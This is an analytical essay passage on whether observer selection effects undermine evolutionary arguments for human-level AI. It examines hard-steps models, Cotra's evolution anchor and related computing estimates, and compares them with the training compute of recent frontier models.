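Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom say we can be highly confident that at most one hard step has occurred since then. The model supports this claim. If there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, the other six are scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell in the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. In his talk, Shulman also thought it unlikely that more than one hard step had occurred since primates emerged 55 to 85 million years ago. The same calculation puts the chance of more than one at 7–11%, so that claim is less secure.

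The model allows for a hard step after the split from chimpanzees, although some readers of the paper have argued that 6 million years is too short for one. The wait for a hard step starts when the step becomes possible, which may have been long before the split. Clever animals might have existed for hundreds of millions of years, each lineage with a minute chance of the crucial change, until it occurred in one of them in the last few million years. Civilisation would follow soon afterwards, since no hard steps remained.

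To rule out even one hard step, we must also assume that the step became possible only around the time of the split, perhaps because it required an ape's brain and hands. Success within 6 million years would then be a coincidence with the same 0.8% probability. We can't tell from the timing alone whether this assumption is true.

Anatomy gives some independent evidence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with few new parts. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees. Selection doesn't favour a mutation that is useful only alongside another until the other is common, so evolution can't build much complex new machinery in that time. This is a good reason to doubt that the human brain needed a long series of inventions, but it doesn't rule out a single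 rare change to an existing brain, which would leave much the same anatomy.

Shulman considered late steps more important for AI than early ones. Engineers don't need to reinvent multicellular life, since they already have computers. He added that AI at the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee may give us little warning before AI reaches the human level.

### Extinctions and dead ends

The model assumes that a step is permanent once taken. But an asteroid could wipe out every creature that carries an innovation, and evolution would have to repeat that step. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this could make the model underestimate the number of hard steps, because successful histories would tend to be ones that got through the vulnerable stages quickly. They expect the effect to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, since a longer history also gives hard steps more chances to occur.

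*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) tested this with a model of six hard steps, each with an expected wait a thousand times longer than the Earth's habitable lifetime. When catastrophes could undo some of the steps, in successful histories those steps came in tight clusters, because each had to happen before the next disaster. If complex life was more fragile than simple life, the steps came faster and faster towards the present. The original model allowed at most one or two hard steps in the past 500 million years, but this version allows more.

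It also weakens the claim about chimpanzees. At the highest catastrophe rate in their model, equivalent to one every 56 million years on Earth, the chance that the last two hard steps both fell within 6 million years rises from 0.8% to about 10%. A catastrophe here is any event that kills off the lineage with the innovation, which might be a single small population. Ordinary extinctions are therefore a bigger problem for Shulman and Bostrom's claim than rare global disasters.

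Dead ends are a more serious problem for the case about AI. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, and whichever design comes first fills every niche and keeps out its rivals. If few designs can be extended to human-level intelligence, most planets get stuck permanently. The few that start with a suitable design were lucky, but we can't tell this from the timing of their evolution, which looks ordinary. We can't tell it from convergent evolution either if all the clever animals inherited that same design.

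Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge this gap and reply that human engineers are better than evolution at switching approaches. That is plausible, but it relies on optimism about engineers, which Shulman and Bostrom say the evolutionary argument can't itself justify.

### Were there any hard steps at all?

Mills and colleagues reject Carter's assumption that life evolved independently of its environment. They propose that the Earth was unfit for complex cells and animals for much of its history, partly for lack of oxygen, and that each new form of life arose fairly quickly once conditions allowed. On this view, humans evolved late because the planet was slow to become suitable. Carter would then lose his reason for ruling out that intelligence typically takes a short time to evolve, and intelligence may be a probable outcome on planets like ours.

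The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. People suspect that these were improbable largely because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues suggest that the first arrivals may have shut out later ones, or that other cases may have left no trace. Their example is an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors acquired photosynthesis 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from plants. Only three such species are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have discovered this second origin. Mills and colleagues offer their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

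Hanson's reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?* (2025), grants that any one of these transitions might have waited for the right conditions. But the gaps between them are similar to each other and to the time the Earth has left, which he considers a remarkable coincidence unless several steps were hard. He also argues that, without hard steps, the absence of other visible civilisations would have to be explained by an enormous stroke of luck of the dead-end kind, either in our past or still ahead of us.

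The even spacing supports Hanson less than it seems to. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between the five candidates range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, but hard steps are evenly spaced only on average. If we place five at random times over 5.6 billion years, the shortest of the six resulting gaps averages 0.16 billion years and the longest 2.3 billion. The gaps in the real record are more even than that, perhaps because people who draw up such lists choose well-spaced events. The match between the typical gap and the time remaining is harder to dismiss.

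If Mills and colleagues are right about the delays but some hard steps remain, the limit on their number is stricter, because the steps had less time to happen. Suppose conditions first allowed animals 600 million years ago, so the window for later steps lasts 1.7 billion years in all. Of the planets where intelligence evolves within that window, 35% would have it within the first 600 million years if there were one hard step, 12% if there were two and 4% if there were three. Even one hard step would be enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

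## How have the paper and its computing estimate been received and used?

In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers accepted the worry about observer effects, but agreed that they do not undermine the evidence from octopus intelligence. He gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role" behind brain emulation, the proposal to copy a human brain in software.

Emulation avoids the selection effect, because someone who copies a brain doesn't need to know how lucky evolution was to produce it. But emulation has its own difficulties. Chalmers guessed that researchers would simulate brain cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he added a century for the rest of the brain's structure and another for the body and its surroundings.

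Another contributor, Arkady Plotnitsky, had suggested that evolution might be too complex to reproduce. Chalmers conceded that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than one brain does, but he argued that artificial evolution only has to produce an intelligent system and can do so by a different route. He said he would be surprised if this took centuries to achieve, and he referred readers to Shulman and Bostrom's discussion of what it would require.

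### Repeating evolution on a computer

That discussion tests the argument from evolutionary algorithms, which depends on computers being fast enough to repeat the natural selection that produced our intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom began by leaving out whatever a programmer could skip, such as the evolution of the chemistry that powers cells, since computers run on electricity. They therefore counted only the evolution that followed the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. A genetic algorithm has to score each candidate, and scoring a brain plausibly means simulating how it develops, learns and behaves. The computing required then depends mainly on the number of neurons simulated.

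Most of those neurons belong to insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, a fruit fly 100,000 and many smaller insects only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, the total would be 10^24, and Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. Our ancestors hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons between them.

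The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second), and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. The most detailed models need 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that, while models that lump neurons together might need 100 to 1,000 times less per neuron than the simple one. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer must also run a billion times faster than real time.

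Shulman and Bostrom gave the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top of that range follows from their inputs, but the bottom does not:

lowest: 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOPS × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOPS

highest: 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOPS × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOPS

The published lower bound is a thousand times too low. Subtracting the saving from simpler models twice would produce exactly this error, but this explanation is only a guess.

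The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion. They wrote that a century would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, a century adds 15 orders of magnitude, which is just about enough to reach 10^31 FLOPS. Their statement is right for the corrected floor, which would take about 120 years to reach, and the ceiling would take nearly 190.

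They also expected shortcuts to reduce the computing needed, perhaps by "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and saw no good way to narrow this range. Much of natural selection goes into things like the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Selection also often works against intelligence, because brains use a lot of energy and learning is little use to an animal that dies young. A programmer could select for intelligence directly, using gradually harder tests. Even so, Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the reduction would be large enough, which left the argument from problem difficulty as the more promising version.

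### From *Superintelligence* to the evolution anchor

Bostrom reused the estimate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed it in an online reading group, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). He took the requirement to be 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS sustained for a year. If success were worth $500 billion, he estimated, one could rent something like 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year, or about 10^20 FLOPS. That falls short by 10 to 20 orders of magnitude, and he expected 35 years of hardware progress to make up about five of those. With the estimate's corrected floor and original ceiling, the shortfall is 14 to 24 orders of magnitude. Christiano still thought the possibility worth studying, since even a 10% chance of such a project becoming affordable within 20 years would be an important fact about AI.

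In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in a report on when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computing needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She measured it in total operations (FLOP), whereas Shulman and Bostrom had used operations per second.

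Cotra assumed that our average ancestor resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOPS, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOPS, or 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared.

We can convert Shulman and Bostrom's figures to the same unit by multiplying them by the seconds in their one-year run, about 3 × 10^7. Their corrected range becomes 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and Cotra's figure is just below it. The figures are close because Cotra's assumptions resemble Shulman and Bostrom's least computationally demanding ones. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so she was in effect allowing about 33 FLOPS for each. Simulating neurons with realistic electrical behavior would raise her total more than 30,000-fold.

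Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that the overall forecast relied little on this number. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. She put 65% on three anchors based on how artificial neural networks scale, with central values of 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP. Another 5% went to the computing a single brain does while growing up, which she adjusted upwards to 10^28 FLOP. The combined median date was about 2050. The evolution anchor served mostly as an upper bound, because about 10^41 FLOP should be enough even if researchers found no better method than evolution's own.

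### What if the Earth was lucky?

That ceiling can be trusted only if 10^41 FLOP reliably produces intelligence. If Hard Intelligence is true, the same amount of computing failed to produce intelligence on nearly every other living planet, so an estimate based on Earth alone is far too low. Forecasters who use evolution as an upper limit have mostly overlooked this.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reviews methods of predicting human-level AI. Language models drafted the text under the researchers' direction. An appendix summarises Shulman and Bostrom's paper and quotes their conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". It also describes Cotra's anchors and lists several weaknesses, such as the huge uncertainty about how much computing a brain does.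 It doesn't connect the selection effect to the anchors, although the effect applies directly to one of them. It also describes the evidence from octopuses, crows and elephants as "unbiased", without mentioning that all these animals could share some lucky inheritance.

Suppose the chance of intelligence evolving on a planet in the time available is 10^-20. This roughly follows from Robin Hanson's model of expanding civilisations, which puts them about a billion light-years apart, with something like 10^20 planets in between. The obvious way to account for luck is to simulate 10^20 planets, which raises the computing estimate from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP.

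There may be a cheaper way. The Earth had a limited time before the sun made it uninhabitable, but a simulated planet can keep going. If intelligence requires N hard steps, the chance of completing them all in time T is proportional to T^N, so running one world k times as long multiplies the chance of success by k^N. To make up a factor of 10^20, we need

k = 10^(20/N).

The extra computing is therefore about 20/N orders of magnitude.

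| Hard steps | Extra orders of magnitude | Total FLOP, starting from 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10 | 10^51 |
| 5 | 4 | 10^45 |
| 10 | 2 | 10^43 |

The timing of evolution on Earth best fits four or five hard steps, which would make the correction quite modest if the steps were about equally hard, as the formula assumes. Suppose instead that there are two steps, and that within the Earth's time limit one has a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10^18. A longer run soon makes the easier step likely, and then the extra time helps only with the harder one. The run has to be about 10^18 times as long, while the formula gives 10^10. Since the timing doesn't show how hard each step was, we should add at least 20/N orders of magnitude, and the true figure could be nearly 20. A longer run also doesn't help if evolution has reached a dead end, though a programmer could start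 again.

The estimate begins with nervous systems, however, so a programmer would not need to repeat any luck involved in the origin of life or of complex cells. If most of the 10^-20 comes from those early steps, the estimate needs little correction. The ceiling would still fail if Hard Intelligence were true in its full form. With a chance of 10^-1000 and five equally hard steps after the first neurons, the correction would be 200 orders of magnitude.

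### The cost of a world to live in

Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that Cotra counted the computation needed to simulate brains but not the surroundings they respond to. A program that learns Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. Shulman and Bostrom had already noticed this omission in their own estimate. They argued that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature and would need much less computation.

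Sempere didn't put a number on the error, but his two examples allow a rough calculation. The game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOPS to run, and a supercomputer built to forecast the weather runs at 6 × 10^16. Both are far less than the 10^25 FLOPS that Cotra assigned to the world's brains, so simulating one shared world at either level of detail would add almost nothing. But weather models divide the air into blocks kilometres wide, which is too coarse for a nematode about a millimetre long. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed its own Minecraft-sized world, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

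In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to develop Sempere's objection but made little progress. They instead started from the energy the Earth receives from the sun and estimated how much computing it could have powered. They got an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the efficiency of the human body, and 6 × 10^40 using that of the brain. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate.

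These bounds are surprisingly low. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. If all of it powered human brains, each using about 20 watts and performing 10^15 FLOPS (Cotra's figure), they would perform nearly 3 × 10^47 FLOP in a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt's figures therefore seem to depend on only a tiny share of that energy reaching nervous systems, and they are no more reliable than the estimate of that share.

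### How much computing has AI needed so far?

No one has tried to repeat evolution at anything like this scale, and AI has advanced by a different method with far less computing. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Many leading models have needed less. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions. One commentator in an online discussion of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guessed that its next big model would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

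| | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected range | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 |
| Cotra's central neural-network anchor | 3 × 10^34 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^28 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 |

Cotra's figures are based on the algorithms of 2020, and today's better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency would leave Grok 4 more than ten orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor.

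The anchor of 10^41 FLOP remains out of reach, and Shulman and Bostrom's doubts about brute-force evolution still look right. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a training run would reach the anchor in about 20 years. But much of the growth has come from spending more money. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, it will fall about 250-fold in those 20 years, and budgets would have to grow almost a trillionfold to make up the rest.

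They could not have known how much engineers would achieve without it. Sarma and colleagues note that by December 2025 a leading model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. Stronger models have followed, though they are not yet human-level in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none reached the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

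So engineers have come a good part of the way to human-level AI with around 15 orders of magnitude less computing than Cotra's estimate for evolution. One reason is that they use gradient descent, which calculates how to change each of a network's billions of internal numbers to reduce its errors, then adjusts them all at once. Each trial in natural selection provides much less information, since a creature's death doesn't show which of its genes were responsible.

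### Did AI find intelligence or borrow it?

Engineers, unlike evolution, also had an enormous quantity of writing by creatures that were already intelligent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes how Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, usually trains its models. A model first learns to compress text, which in practice means predicting it. It then learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

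If these models mainly learn patterns of thought that people have written down, their success is little evidence of whether intelligence was hard to evolve. Any civilisation able to train a language model has a store of its own writing to train it on, whether such civilisations arise on every second planet or on 1 in 10^1000. The selection effect that weakened the original argument would then weaken this new evidence too.

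The borrowed work could be very large. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 30 years, and each brain performs 10^15 FLOPS, human thought so far amounts to about 10^35 FLOP, some 200 million times the computing used to train Grok 4. Only a tiny part of that thinking was written down, but the written part often came from long trial and error. Evolution's search also produced the brains that did the thinking.

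Still, borrowing from human text can't be the whole explanation, because engineers also had to find a learning method that could extract general skills from it. Our existence didn't guarantee that they would find one within a few decades of trying. In this respect their success is like the evolution of sonar, which we could easily have failed to observe. If workable designs for intelligence were as rare as Hard Intelligence implies, we might have expected the search for a learning method to fail even with all the world's books to learn from.

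The success of neural networks also bears on the worry that the first neurons were extraordinarily hard to evolve. Artificial neurons do little more than add up weighted signals, yet networks of them can now reason, write and program, so much of intelligence seems to work without any subtler machinery that real neurons contain. This is weaker evidence about how hard it was for neurons to evolve, because engineers borrowed the general idea of a neuron from nature.

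A cleaner test would be to train a system without human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this for Go and chess in 2017, becoming stronger than any human by playing against itself. But skill at board games doesn't extend to general thought, and the games' rules make it easy to generate practice and score the results. No one has produced general intelligence in a simulated world whose inhabitants start with nothing to imitate. Reinforcement learning on a model already trained on text is a partial test, because the model can discover solutions that no person has written down but starts from what people already know.

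Language models show that a fairly simple learner can acquire much of human intelligence once some already exists, in their case by training on human writing. Evolution had a harder task because it started from worms. This difference matters a good deal for the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. It hardly matters for whether engineers will build human-level AI, because the writing exists and anyone can train on it.
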